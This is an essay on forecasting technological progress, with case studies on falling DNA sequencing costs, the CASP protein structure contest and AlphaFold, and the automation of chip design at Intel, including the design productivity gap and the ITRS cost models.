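The grants were more informative because they specified target costs and a timeframe. In October 2004, when sequencing a mammalian genome cost at least $10 million, NHGRI (2004) announced more than $38 million in awards. Eleven teams were to develop methods that could cut the cost to about $100,000 within five years, and seven were to work towards $1,000 over a longer period.

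The five-year expectation proved accurate. The reported cost fell from $108,065 in July 2009 to $70,333 that October, five years after the announcement. Extending the trend between September 2001 and October 2004 to October 2009 would have given about $1.3 million. GEN's *Firms Take on the $100,000 Challenge* (March 2005), a trade report, found that many commercial and academic groups had also taken up the challenge.

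Still, a funder's target is weak evidence by itself, because agencies sometimes miss their targets. Someone reading the list of grants in 2004 could reasonably have expected a large fall in cost without knowing which machine would bring it about. The list included two awards worth $7 million to 454 but none to Solexa, whose technology soon dominated production. Several of the teams working towards $1,000 were developing nanopores, tiny holes used to identify bases as DNA passes through them, but the institute's programme director said "we are not there yet" of that technology in August 2010.

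JASON had been in a similar position in 1997, when it named single-molecule sequencing, mass spectrometry, hybridisation arrays and microfluidics as promising alternatives to Sanger sequencing but judged that none was mature enough for the expansion the project needed soon. It therefore recommended improving Sanger sequencing as well as spending more on the alternatives. That was good advice for a 2005 deadline, because the project finished with Sanger machines in 2003 and their replacements did not take over production until about five years later.

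The papers of 2005 were much stronger evidence, because they reported working machines. *Genome Sequencing in Open Microfabricated High Density Picoliter Reactors* (Margulies, Egholm and colleagues, 2005) presented 454's system, which read 25 million bases in a four-hour run with at least 99 percent accuracy. Its throughput was about 100 times that of Sanger sequencing. A human genome at 10-fold coverage would have needed 1,200 runs, or 200 days of continuous work by one machine. That was far less machine time than 100 Sanger machines working for three months, although the system was demonstrated on bacteria with genomes more than a thousand times smaller than a human's.

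Four days later Church's laboratory published a different design in *Accurate Multiplex Polony Sequencing of an Evolved Bacterial Genome* (Shendure, Porreca and colleagues, 2005). The team fixed millions of DNA-coated beads in a gel and read them with an ordinary fluorescence microscope. They sequenced a strain of the bacterium *E. coli* with less than one error per million bases in the final sequence, and they reported in the abstract that the cost per base was about one-ninth that of conventional sequencing.

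A reader in 2005 could have compared that figure with the break-even point. If the method needed five times as much sequence as Sanger, as the institute later assumed for Illumina machines, a genome would cost 5/9 as much as with Sanger, so by that estimate the method was already near or past break-even. But Scientific American reported that the raw accuracy was still at least ten times worse than Sanger's, and the low error rate in the final sequence depended on reading each position many times.

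Forecasters noticed these results immediately. Rob Carlson, known for plotting the productivity of DNA sequencing and synthesis over time, wrote that his email was "ringing off the hook" with questions about how 454's machine fitted his curves. By 2006, about two years before the cost series changed, the AAAS news feature *The Race for the $1000 Genome* was telling a wide audience that fast, cheap genetic analysis would soon be a reality.

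The first commercial machines removed another doubt about the method by letting customers run it outside the laboratory that had invented it. But customers might have bought them for small genomes or special projects, so sales did not show that the machines were cheaper for large-scale work. When the institute first included 454's machines in January 2008, the estimated cost of a genome was $3.06 million, a little under half the Sanger figure. The larger drop came over the next three reports, after Illumina and SOLiD machines (a third design) had replaced 454's in the series. The estimate fell to $1.35 million in April, $752,080 in July and $342,502 in October, about a ninth of the January figure.

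Extrapolating the cost series therefore misled forecasters in the strict sense from 2005 onwards, because public evidence of a much cheaper method already existed. The case is weaker for 2003 or 2004, when a forecaster had the institute's ambitions and a list of projects, most of which had not yet produced a working machine.

### The plateau after 2012

The new trend soon became as misleading as the old one. From October 2007 to January 2012, the cost of a genome halved about every five months. At that rate, a genome would have cost about $41 in April 2015. The reported cost was $4,211, roughly 100 times higher.

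Wetterstrand and LoTempio do not explain the slowdown. One possible cause is weaker competition. By the start of 2013, Illumina's machines were so dominant that the institute stopped collecting figures for 454 and SOLiD.

The next large drop came in mid-2015, when the reported cost fell from $4,211 to $1,363 in one quarter. The chemistry hardly changed this time, but Illumina had released the HiSeq X Ten, which gained throughput by running many instruments in parallel. The cost then stayed mostly between $1,000 and $1,500 for about four years and first fell below $1,000 in November 2019. News articles in 2010 had predicted a $1,000 genome within three to five years, which was close but several years too early by the institute's measure.

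## Protein structure prediction: a whole-task score and the component beneath it

Cheap DNA sequencing gave biologists the sequences of many millions of proteins, but not their shapes. A protein is a chain of amino acids whose order depends on a gene. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Structure prediction means working out that shape from the sequence by computer.

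For about ten years, the main score for whole predicted structures hardly rose on the hardest proteins. Then the leading team's median went from about 40 out of 100 in 2016 to 59 in 2018 and 87 in 2020. Researchers also tracked a smaller part of the problem, predicting which amino acids touch each other. That measure gave some warning of the gains up to 2018, but it was flat between 2018 and 2020, when the score for whole structures made its largest jump.

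### The CASP contest and its score

The main test of prediction methods is the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest that John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis started in 1994. Every two years the organisers collect proteins whose unpublished structures experimenters have just solved or are about to solve, and send only the sequences to the competing teams. Teams have three weeks to return a structure, and automatic servers have 72 hours. Assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures without knowing which team made each prediction, as Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019) explain in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, their overview of the 2018 round.

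Some of the proteins have a recognisable relative with a known structure, which teams can use as a template. The others, called free-modelling targets, have no such relative, and until recently predictions for them were much worse.

The main score is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the predicted structure over the experimental one and measure how far one carbon atom in each amino acid is from its true position. The score is the average of four percentages, as *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* explains:

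GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈)/4.

Here P₁, P₂, P₄ and P₈ are the percentages of these atoms within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre) of the right position. If a model puts every atom 3 Å out of place, P₁ and P₂ are 0, P₄ and P₈ are 100, and the score is 50. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that a random model scores 20 to 30. Above about 50, the overall fold is usually right, and above about 75, many of the details are right too. Moult regards a score of about 90 as competitive with experiments.

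GDT_TS leaves out a lot that biologists care about. It uses one atom per amino acid, so it ignores the side chains. It also covers the whole protein, and AlQuraishi (2019) points out in *AlphaFold at CASP13* that good overall agreement can hide errors in the active site, the small region of a protein where its chemical reactions take place. A stricter version, GDT_HA, halves the four distances and would give the model with 3 Å errors only 25.

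But GDT_TS gives partial credit, so all-or-nothing marking cannot explain why this score stayed flat, even though such marking explains some of the sudden jumps in language models' abilities.

### Scores on proteins with no known relative

AlQuraishi, a biologist who develops prediction methods, describes ten years of relative stagnation on free-modelling targets, which ended with the rounds of 2014 and 2016. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* (Pearce and Zhang, 2021) gives averages for several rounds using another measure, the TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 means the overall fold is right. The table shows these averages beside contact precision, the share of predicted contacts that are real. The precision figures come from CASP's website and the organisers' overviews, and the medians come from *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*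 (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021).

| Round | Best contact precision | Mean TM-score, best model for each protein | Median GDT_TS, leading team |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASP7 (2006) | about 20% | 0.38 | |
| CASP11 (2014) | 27% | 0.47 | |
| CASP12 (2016) | 47% | 0.56 | about 40 |
| CASP13 (2018) | 70% | 0.65 | 58.9 |
| CASP14 (2020), without AlphaFold 2 | about 70% | 0.69 | |
| CASP14 (2020), AlphaFold 2 alone | | 0.84 | 87 |

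Between 2006 and 2014 the mean TM-score rose by 0.09 over four rounds. It then rose by 0.09 in each of the next two rounds, four times as fast. At the earlier pace it would not have reached 0.84, AlphaFold 2's average in 2020, until about 2047.

The slow average hid some successes. According to CASP, methods made sustained progress on small proteins of up to 120 amino acids, and in 2014 a team predicted a new fold of 256 amino acids with unprecedented accuracy for that size. The article *AlphaFold developers Demis Hassabis and John Jumper share the 2023 Albert Lasker award* reports that David Baker's laboratory made an accurate prediction without a template in the same round by looking for positions that mutate together. A forecaster who read the individual results in 2014 would have had more reason to expect a change than one who read only the average.

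### How contact prediction works

Free modelling traditionally meant searching through an enormous number of possible shapes for one with low energy. Contact prediction narrows the search by using evidence from evolution.

A program first searches databases for related proteins, many of them from other species, and lines up their sequences so that matching positions share a column. It then looks for pairs of columns that change together. *Protein tertiary structure modeling driven by deep learning and contact distance* gives the example of two amino acids that touch in the folded protein. If a mutation makes one positively charged, the other has to become negatively charged for the two to stay in contact. Positions that repeatedly change together are therefore probably close in space, even if they are far apart along the chain. The program lists the most likely contacts, usually defined as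 pairs within 8 Å, and a folding program looks for a shape that fits them.

Researchers proposed this method in 1994, but it had a statistical problem. If position A touches B and B touches C, then A and C also tend to change together, although they may not touch. Early methods examined one pair at a time and misclassified many of these indirect links as contacts. Later methods fitted all pairs at once, so they could separate direct links from indirect ones.

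CASP measures precision on a method's most confident contact predictions, taking one for every five amino acids in the protein. It counts only pairs at least 24 positions apart on the chain, since near neighbours are often close in space anyway. For a protein of 150 amino acids, CASP would score 30 predictions. About 8 of them would be right at the 2014 precision of 27 percent, 14 at the 2016 precision of 47 percent, and 21 at the 2018 precision of 70 percent.

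The improvement in 2016 was broad, with 26 methods beating the best method of 2014. The size of the improvement is less certain. In *Improved protein contact predictions with the MetaPSICOV2 server in CASP12*, Buchan and Jones (2017) reported an average precision of 43 percent for their program but warned that limitations in the assessment may have inflated its results.

Growing sequence databases made these gains possible but do not explain their timing. AlQuraishi notes that the statistical groundwork dates from the 1990s, when researchers had too few related sequences to test it outside simulation. Yet precision stayed near 20 percent from 2000 to 2014 while the databases grew enormously. Kryshtafovych and colleagues credit the 2016 jump mainly to better handling of indirect links. The methods still needed at least several hundred suitable sequences per protein.

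One growing source of sequences was metagenomics, the sequencing of all the DNA in a sample of soil, lake water or gut contents. Pearce and Zhang consider it important because it supplied related sequences for proteins that had few. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found only a modest effect by 2018, although it helped with two free-modelling targets.

The rise from 47 to 70 percent came from deep neural networks. A contact map is a grid with one row and one column for each amino acid and a mark wherever two of them touch. Researchers could therefore treat it as an image and use networks designed for image recognition. *Accurate De Novo Prediction of Protein Contact Map by Ultra-Deep Learning Model* (Wang and colleagues, 2017) predicted all of a protein's contacts together, which let the network use patterns across the whole map. The predicted contacts led to the correct fold for many more test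 proteins than earlier methods did. The new networks also needed fewer related sequences.

### Why the final score responded late

By 2012 several groups had used correlated mutations to predict contacts in real proteins, but scores in the 2014 contest barely reflected their progress. In the blog post *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), AlQuraishi explains that most of the 2014 free-modelling targets had too few known relatives for the method to work. The average score therefore depended on which proteins the organisers received, as well as on how good the methods were.

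Turning better contacts into better structures also took time. Deep networks were already improving contact prediction in 2016, but AlQuraishi notes that the leading method was not yet ready to contribute to predicting whole structures. Wang and colleagues published their results in January 2017, and the next CASP results came out in December 2018. A contest held every two years can by itself add a delay that long.

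The organisers, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), give another reason in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, their overview of the 2020 round. They write that a precision just under 50 percent was still too low to have a big effect on whole structures. In the example of 30 predicted contacts, 16 would be wrong, and a folding program that tried to satisfy them all would pull the chain out of shape. At 70 percent precision, only 9 would be wrong.

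Although this case resembles the multi-step tasks described earlier, Pearce and Zhang's averages do not show that gains in contact precision counted for more once precision was fairly high. Contact precision rose by about 20 points in each of the two rounds after 2014, and the mean TM-score rose by 0.09 both times. AlQuraishi also judged the 2016 advance about as large as DeepMind's in 2018, though it got few headlines. The longest delay was therefore between the first successful papers and the 2016 contest. A forecaster who relied on the flat average during those years was misled, even though better evidence was already in print.

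### AlphaFold in 2018

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, first entered CASP in 2018. Like its rivals, its system, AlphaFold, used aligned sequences and a deep network, but it predicted distances instead of just contacts. For each pair of amino acids, the network estimated the probability of each of a range of distances. AlphaFold turned these probabilities into an energy function, in which likely distances had low energy, and adjusted the chain step by step to lower the total energy.

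Jinbo Xu's group had independently developed distance prediction and posted a paper a few weeks before the results became public. Some researchers expected Xu to win. AlphaFold made fuller use of the predicted probabilities, and its network was much deeper than earlier ones.

AlphaFold's median score on free-modelling targets in 2018 was 58.9, against about 40 for the leading team in 2016. AlQuraishi estimated that it had made about two rounds' worth of progress at the recent rate. Yang Zhang's second-placed team had made about one, using simple contacts and a better folding program. AlQuraishi thought that without AlphaFold the field might have combined Xu's distances with Zhang's folding program by 2020. AlphaFold therefore sped up a change that was already under way, and contact precision had been a useful early signal of that change.

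### AlQuraishi's forecast and the 2020 result

In a December 2018 blog post, AlQuraishi suggested that if the trend continued, the mean GDT_TS on free-modelling targets might reach about 85 in two more rounds, or four years. At that level, he would consider the problem solved for the overall fold. The published letter of May 2019 called this "conceivable" in about five years. Both versions were conditional, and in the blog post he added that he saw no real reason to expect the trend to continue without new ideas.

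In November 2020, AlphaFold 2 scored a median of 87.0 on free-modelling targets and 92.4 on all targets, according to DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020). The forecast was for a mean score, which a few bad predictions can pull well below the median. But the organisers' trend line for the best models, most of them AlphaFold 2's, was still about 85 for the most difficult proteins. A system had therefore reached roughly the forecast level 18 months after the letter, instead of five years.

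When readers praised the forecast, AlQuraishi said it had been wrong. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), he wrote that he had privately expected most proteins to score above 90 only in the late 2020s, but about two-thirds did in 2020. He had also expected a typical error of 4 Å by 2022, but AlphaFold 2's was 1.6 Å. Even after hearing that DeepMind would declare the problem solved, he guessed a median score of about 80.

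The next-best team was roughly where he had expected the field to be, so his estimate of the general pace was reasonable, but he did not foresee how far one team would pull ahead. The leading team matters more to a forecast of automation than the average team, because others can adopt a method once it works.

A simple extrapolation would have come closer. The leading team's median rose by 18.9 points between 2016 and 2018. Another rise of that size would have brought it to about 78 in 2020, and the same rate would have brought it to 85 late in 2021. But this trend is based on just two results, and its 2020 value is still nine points below what AlphaFold 2 achieved.

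### What contact accuracy did not foretell

Contact precision stayed at about 70 percent between 2018 and 2020. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suggest that this was because researchers had put most of their effort into predicting distances. Pearce and Zhang add that the 2020 targets were harder, since more of them had few known relatives. Forecasters could have used contact precision to anticipate the earlier gains, but not the next one.

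Other teams also improved substantially. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that automatic servers in 2020 roughly matched the best results of any team in 2018. Without AlphaFold 2, the mean TM-score of the best free-modelling predictions rose only from 0.65 to 0.69, but the 2018 figure includes the first AlphaFold's models. DeepMind was still far ahead. AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.84, while the runner-up, Baker's group, averaged 0.61, according to the review *Protein Structure Prediction*. Other groups achieved a higher GDT_TS than AlphaFold 2 on only four of the contest's targets.

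Unlike AlphaFold 2, earlier systems first reduced the aligned sequences to statistics about pairs of positions, which discarded information. A network then predicted distances between positions, and a separate folding program looked for a shape that fit them. The distances could contradict one another, because nothing in the network ruled out impossible combinations, such as A being 5 Å from B, B being 5 Å from C, and A being 20 Å from C. In such cases, the folding program had to find a compromise.

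AlphaFold 2 worked from the aligned sequences themselves. It used attention, a technique from language processing in which a network learns which parts of its input to combine. Attention can connect any two positions directly, whereas image networks mainly combine neighbouring parts of the map. This suits proteins, because parts that are far apart along the chain can touch when it folds. The network repeatedly used its inferences about the shape to reinterpret the sequences, and used the sequences to revise those inferences. A final module produced three-dimensional coordinates, and the system fed these back through the network to refine them.

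DeepMind also trained the whole network together, so an error in the final structure led to adjustments at every stage. In earlier systems, the network had learned to predict distances, which were only a step towards the final structure. AlphaFold 2's accuracy in the contest hardly depended on how many related sequences were available, but in DeepMind's larger tests it fell somewhat when there were fewer than about 30.

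Many of these ideas were already public. Researchers had introduced attention-based networks for language in 2017, and AlQuraishi and another group had each built a system trained end to end, from sequence to structure. AlQuraishi's letter listed this approach among the possible ways forward. But his system did poorly in the 2018 contest, and neither system could compete with the best methods based on aligned sequences. A forecaster who judged the approach by its early scores would have dismissed it.

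One possible warning came in 2020, months before the contest, when CASP participants predicted the structures of ten proteins from the virus that causes Covid-19. Experimenters later solved two of the structures and found DeepMind's models by far the most accurate. At the time, though, only one of the community's programs for estimating accuracy ranked a DeepMind model first, and only for one protein. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suggest that programs which rely on agreement between models failed because DeepMind's differed so much from everyone else's. Nobody had a reliable way to interpret this early evidence of the advance.

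Another component would have misled forecasters in the opposite direction. In 2008 CASP added a contest for refinement, making small corrections to a nearly right structure. The organisers assumed that reaching atomic accuracy would require simulating the physical forces between atoms. In 2020 only four refinement methods improved their starting models on average. Progress seemed to have stalled partly because teams had begun to refine their models before submitting them, which left less to correct in the starting models. Still, anyone who thought refinement was an essential last step would have concluded that atomic accuracy was far off. AlphaFold 2 reached it without a separate refinement step of that kind.

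Contact precision and refinement therefore stopped being useful signals when the method changed. From 2018 to 2020, forecasters knew that progress was fast and that it might need new ideas, but they had no public evidence that DeepMind had found them. The flat scores of those years did not mislead forecasters in the way the flat average before 2016 had.

### What a structure costs

DeepMind states that experimental methods can take years of work per structure and need equipment costing millions of dollars. AlQuraishi reports that, according to DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, AlphaFold 2 used between 5 and 40 graphics processors for hours to days on each prediction in the contest. If renting a processor costs $2 an hour, a prediction would cost $30 using 5 processors for three hours, or $5,760 using 40 for three days.

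Training the network took the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics processors for a few weeks. At the same assumed price, three weeks would cost about $100,000 to $200,000. This leaves out salaries and failed experiments, which probably cost far more, but DeepMind did not have to pay for these again with each new protein. In July 2022 it released predictions for nearly all catalogued proteins, so a biologist who needs one of these structures can often download it. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* (2025), a review of research on taste and smell, counts AlphaFold 2 among the most important methods for predicting structures accurately.

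Predictions also became easier to check. AlphaFold 2 estimates the error at each position in the structure it predicts, and it scored 0.91 out of 1 on CASP's measure of how good such estimates are. Biologists can therefore decide which parts of a prediction to trust without first determining the structure by experiment. The predictions would have been much less useful without these estimates.

Predictions also speed up experiments. X-ray crystallography, the most common experimental method, records how a crystal of the protein scatters X-rays, and researchers often need an approximate model to interpret the pattern. Andrei Lupas, a CASP assessor, said AlphaFold 2's models had let his team solve a structure they had been stuck on for nearly a decade. Researchers also used AlphaFold 2's models to help solve four of the structures in the 2020 contest.

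AlphaFold 2 predicted individual domains, the sections of a protein that fold largely by themselves, more accurately than whole proteins with more than one domain. Pearce and Zhang examined 12 such proteins and found an average TM-score of 0.91 for the separate domains but 0.82 for the whole proteins. In one protein, all three domains scored at least 0.96, but the whole protein scored only 0.69 because the domains were in the wrong positions relative to each other.

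Groups of proteins that bind together were even harder to predict in 2020, but by 2022 modified versions of AlphaFold had nearly doubled the accuracy of the predicted contact surfaces, according to CASP. The 2022 contest also added tests on how proteins bind drugs and on proteins that take more than one shape, as The Decoder reported in *CASP15*. Scores on single proteins, the old measure, improved only moderately. They were nearly flat again, this time because there was little left to gain.

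Researchers still need experiments to check such predictions and to supply training data. AlphaFold 2 was trained on about 170,000 experimental structures, which laboratories had collected over decades. Bouatta and colleagues doubt that the approach will transfer easily to RNA and other molecules with fewer known structures. They also point out that most of the training structures came from crystals, so the system may predict a protein's shape in a crystal when its shape in a living cell is different.

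Cheaper structures have a limited effect on the cost of a new drug. AlQuraishi argued in 2020 that even fast, routine crystallography would not fundamentally change drug discovery, because most of the money is spent on later stages, when researchers study a drug's effects on the body. Structure prediction had removed one obstacle near the start of the process, but those later stages were still the main constraint.

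## Chip design: average productivity and the moving bottleneck

In chip design, as in drug development, removing one bottleneck has tended to expose another. Since the 1970s, each time software took over a task that was holding up projects, a different task became the bottleneck.

The usual measure of progress in chip design is average productivity, the number of transistors or logic gates that one engineer designs in a year. An often-quoted estimate is that it rose 21 percent a year. But some design tasks were automated within a few years. Intel's engineers turned control logic into circuit drawings by hand for a processor released in 1982, and software did the whole job for one released in 1989. Average productivity was a reasonable guide to the cost of a complete chip, but it gave little indication of which tasks people would still be doing.

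### From a description to a layout

A digital chip is made of transistors, which act as switches and are connected to form logic gates. A NAND gate, for example, outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1. *Limitations and Challenges of Computer-Aided Design Technology for CMOS VLSI* (Bryant, Cheng and colleagues, 2001) describes the standard route from an idea to a layout. The main steps of that route had stayed the same since the late 1980s.

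The designer first describes the chip's behaviour in a hardware description language such as Verilog. The description specifies how data move between registers, the chip's small internal stores, on each tick of the clock, and how the data are changed on the way. Engineers call this the register-transfer level, or RTL. Logic synthesis software then simplifies the logic and turns it into a list of gates and connections, using only gates from a library of ready-made designs. Layout software gives each gate a position (placement) and draws the wires between them (routing). The result is the pattern that a factory prints on silicon.

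Verification accompanies all these steps. Engineers check whether the description does what they intended, and whether the gates and layout still match it. They mostly use simulation, feeding test inputs to a software model of the chip and checking the outputs. An error that isn't caught before the chip is made can force the company to pay for another round of manufacturing.

The work also differs between parts of a processor. The data path holds numbers and does arithmetic on them. A 32-bit processor repeats much of it 32 times, once for each bit, so careful manual work on one copy improves all 32. Control logic determines what the data path does at each step. It is irregular, so an engineer who draws it by hand can use each piece only once.

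### The design productivity gap

The number of transistors that fit on a chip has grown faster than the number an engineer can design. The industry calls this the design productivity gap. The usual figures, which Raghunathan, in *Design Complexity and Need for EDA*, credits to the industry consortium SEMATECH, are 58 percent a year for complexity and 21 percent for productivity. The ratio between them therefore grows by a factor of 1.58/1.21, or about 1.31, each year. It grows tenfold in

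ln(10)/ln(1.58/1.21) ≈ 8.6 years.

Over those 8.6 years, complexity rises about 52-fold and productivity about 5-fold, so engineers could be about five times as productive as before and still seem to be falling far behind.

Raghunathan's lecture slides also give SEMATECH's staffing figures. A chip with 13 million transistors needed 210 people for three years in 1997, at a cost of $90 million. A chip with 130 million transistors would need 800 people in 2002, at a cost of $360 million. The number of transistors rises tenfold but output per person rises only 2.6-fold, so the team must be 3.8 times as large. This assumes companies fill every chip with as many transistors as the factory can print.

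Average designer productivity is uncertain. ITRS's *Design* (2001), a chapter of the semiconductor industry's technology roadmap, uses estimates by the research firm Gartner Dataquest of 4,000 gates per designer per year in 1990 and 91,000 in 2001. Productivity therefore grew 32.8 percent a year, and at that rate the gap between chip complexity and productivity would take about 13 years to grow tenfold. A Japanese industry group put productivity in 1999 at 360,000 gates a year for newly designed logic, more than six times Dataquest's figure for that year. Combining Dataquest's 1990 figure with the Japanese one for 1999 gives growth of 65 percent a year, faster than complexity grew. The two groups probably counted differently, so this is not a serious estimate, but it shows how much the size of the gap depends on how gates are counted.

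Transistor counts also give easy and hard transistors equal weight. Intel's 486 processor had 1.2 million transistors and 8 kilobytes of on-chip memory. If each bit of that memory used six transistors, a common design, the memory accounted for about 390,000 transistors, or a third of the total, but engineers had to design the one-bit cell only once. A company can therefore raise its transistors per engineer just by adding memory.

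### Intel's early processors

The history of Intel's design tools shows how individual tasks could change quickly while average productivity rose steadily. The main account is *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel*, by Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues. All four authors worked on the tools or processors, and Pat Gelsinger managed the design of the 486. They warn that their memories may contain errors, and they give no before-and-after figures for most of the gains they describe.

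In the 1970s Intel's engineers drew circuits with pencil and paper, transistor by transistor, and draftsmen turned the drawings into layouts. Simulation could handle a few hundred transistors at most. The layouts were dense but hard to change. *Reverse engineering standard cell logic in the Intel 386 processor* (Shirriff, 2024) recounts that Federico Faggin, who designed the Z80 processor for another company, had to erase three weeks of work when the last few transistors would not fit.

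An early attempt at automation failed. In the mid-1970s Intel built a program that simulated logic gates, and engineers converted the circuits of its 8086 processor into a form the program could use. But the 8086 used clever transistor arrangements that did not match standard gates, and the program produced many irrelevant warnings about timing. A forecaster seeing this could reasonably have concluded that working with gates did not suit processors.

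For the 286, released in 1982 with 134,000 transistors, engineers began with an RTL model written as a computer program. They translated most of it into circuit drawings by hand, then simulated both versions and compared them at each clock tick. Software already simplified and laid out a few regular arrays of control logic.

### Automatic layout on the 386

Intel scheduled 50 person-years to design the 386, which had about twice as many transistors as the 286, but the project fell behind. *Unusual circuits in the Intel 386's standard cell logic* (2025) attributes the delay to design methods that were inadequate for the chip's complexity. Albert Yu, who managed Intel's microprocessor division, wanted a new processor every two years and thought this would require new tools. Yu and Gelsinger visited the University of California, Berkeley, where researchers were developing software for logic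 synthesis and layout.

The 386 team built its control logic from standard cells, ready-made gates of equal height that fit together in rows. A Berkeley program called TimberWolf placed the cells by simulated annealing, a method that moves cells at random and keeps changes that shorten the wiring. Early on, it also keeps some that lengthen it, to avoid getting stuck with a mediocre arrangement, and it accepts fewer of these as it runs. Intel wrote its own routing program because it could not buy a suitable one in 1984.

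According to Shirriff, the software placed and wired 2,254 gates in seven weeks, and the chip was finished ahead of schedule. Those gates contained just over 10,000 of the chip's 285,000 transistors, or about 4 percent. Measured by transistors, automatic layout had barely started, but it had taken over much of the irregular logic, which needed a lot of manual work per transistor.

Bell Labs had researched standard cells in the early 1970s, and a trade magazine still called such methods "futuristic" in 1980. Intel was slow to adopt them partly because of the type of transistor it used. Its earlier processors used NMOS, a technology in which a gate works only if its transistors have the right relative strengths, so engineers chose transistor sizes for each gate. The 386 used CMOS, which needs less power and works with a wide range of transistor sizes. This reduced the benefit of custom gates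 and made a shared library practical. Intel's move to CMOS was therefore an early sign of automatic layout, but it would not have shown up in productivity figures.

Sceptics on the project relented when they saw the results. Shirriff quotes a member of the 386 team who said that if managers had known a graduate student's tool was so important, "they would never have let us use it." This is hard to reconcile with the history by Gelsinger and colleagues, in which Yu proposed using Berkeley's methods. Perhaps senior managers supported the research without knowing how much the schedule depended on one student's program.

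### From description to layout on the 486

The 486 had over four times as many transistors as the 386 and reused much less of the previous design. Intel doubted it could find, train and manage enough extra engineers to do the work the old way. It decided to build a system called RLS (RTL to Layout Synthesis) that would turn RTL descriptions into layouts automatically, although several of the parts did not exist yet.

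The core of RLS was MIS, an experimental program that graduate students at Berkeley were still developing. When the project began in 1986, its director, Gene Hill, considered running a conservative plan in parallel. He asked Gary Gannot, Intel's representative at Berkeley, whether the students' code would be reliable enough. Gannot, who was proud to be part of the MIS team, said yes. Hill committed to the RLS plan and gave up 15 job openings in his own budget so that the tools department could hire engineers.

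RLS compiled the description and separated the storage elements from the logic between them. MIS simplified each block of logic and expressed it as a network of generic NAND gates. A step that Berkeley added at Intel's request then replaced the generic gates with actual gates from the library. RLS put the storage elements back and passed the complete list of gates to the placement and routing programs. Intel's own software analysed the timing and adjusted the sizes of gates.

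Gelsinger and colleagues attribute the success of RLS to a combination of CMOS with its cell library, a formal description language and synthesis software, and argue that none of these could have transformed productivity alone. Their reasoning follows from what each one did:

- The library gave the software a fixed set of parts with known shapes and delays. Without it, someone would have had to design and size each gate that the software called for.
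- The language gave the software an exact description to translate. Ordinary programming languages could describe what a circuit did, but lacked precise rules for turning that description into hardware. Intel therefore created its own language, iHDL, and used it until 2005.
- The synthesis software did the translation. Without it, engineers would have had a clear description and a good library but would still have drawn the circuits between them by hand.

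A forecaster who tracked only one of these would have seen little benefit from it until the others were ready. The library also faced internal opposition, because each project group wanted some cells of its own. Gelsinger and colleagues call creating the library one of the most difficult and political jobs at the company.

Intel used RLS only for the control logic of the 486, and engineers still designed the data path by hand to make it dense and fast. The method spread well beyond Intel. Several other companies had similar projects in the 1980s, and suppliers of design software later standardised the approach.

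Forecasters could have looked for early signals in verification tools. Gelsinger and colleagues note that at each level of design, from layout up to logic, engineers usually found verification the most painful problem and automated it first. Synthesis at that level came much later. This order fits the break-even formula, in which the threshold falls when checking takes less effort.

### Data paths and verification

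On the Pentium, released in 1993, RLS produced the control logic without difficulty, and the data path became the bottleneck. It was much more complex than the 486's, and engineers still converted the RTL description into circuit drawings by hand. Turning the drawings into layouts was especially slow. Layout designers already had a new editor that let them work with symbols, but they kept drawing individual shapes. Once they had some basic training and a few extra tools, their productivity tripled within weeks. Much of the possible gain had been available while average productivity stayed low.

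Engineers also had to check hand-drawn circuits against the RTL description. Simulating both took a lot of computing time and missed some errors. Gadi Singer, who co-wrote the history, developed a tool that converted the drawings back into logical expressions and compared them mathematically with the original. This was a form of formal verification, which proves that a property holds for every possible input instead of testing examples. Engineers no longer had to write tests for this comparison, and the tool used a fraction of the computing time that simulation did.

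Checking that the RTL description was itself correct was much harder. In the comparison, software only had to show that two complete descriptions were equivalent. To check the RTL, engineers first had to define precisely how the whole processor should behave, then check that behaviour across an enormous number of situations. Even division alone has too many possible inputs to test exhaustively, since two 64-bit numbers can form 2^128 pairs.

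The Pentium went on sale with an error in its division circuit that gave slightly wrong answers for rare pairs of numbers. Shirriff reports that engineers had removed entries from a lookup table because of a mistaken proof that the chip did not need them. Replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million. The company then worked with academic researchers on formally verifying arithmetic circuits and set up a research laboratory for design tools.

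Formal verification had looked promising as a replacement for simulation, but Gelsinger and colleagues write that "the promise did not fully materialize." Intel widely used it to check that gates match an RTL description. To find errors in the description itself, engineers still relied mainly on simulation, which used more than 80 percent of computing resources when the history was written. Formal verification's success at checking gates was therefore a poor predictor of its success at finding errors in the description.

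By 2001, according to ITRS, verification engineers outnumbered design engineers two to one on microprocessor projects. Under the bottleneck formula, automating all the design engineers' work would have saved only a third of the engineering labour on such a team.

### The roadmap's design cost model

ITRS has also estimated how much money better design methods save. In 2001, it estimated that a handheld organiser chip with 3 million logic gates would cost about $15 million to design, compared with $342 million without the innovations introduced since 1993.

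Both figures come from a model that divides the number of gates by one designer's annual output and multiplies by the annual cost of a designer with software, about $457,000 in 2001. The chip takes 33 designer-years at 91,000 gates a year and 750 at the 1990 rate of 4,000. The 23-fold difference in cost comes entirely from the model's productivity estimates. Nobody tried to design such a chip with 1990 methods. ITRS suggests that without new tools companies might have settled for less valuable chips, in which case they would not have spent the $342 million.

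The model attributes much of the gain to reuse. Companies began to copy blocks from earlier designs or other suppliers, which raised estimated productivity about sixfold between 1995 and 1999. The other changes (better layout tools, more integrated software and broader roles for engineers) together raised it about 3.7-fold. A forecaster who followed only automation would have missed the largest source of the gain, because reuse lets engineers skip a task rather than automate it.

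By the model's figures, the cost per gate fell from about $70 in 1990 to $5 in 2001, halving roughly every three years. This was much slower than the fall in sequencing costs after 2007. The cost of a whole chip did not fall in the same way, because companies used the savings to design larger chips.

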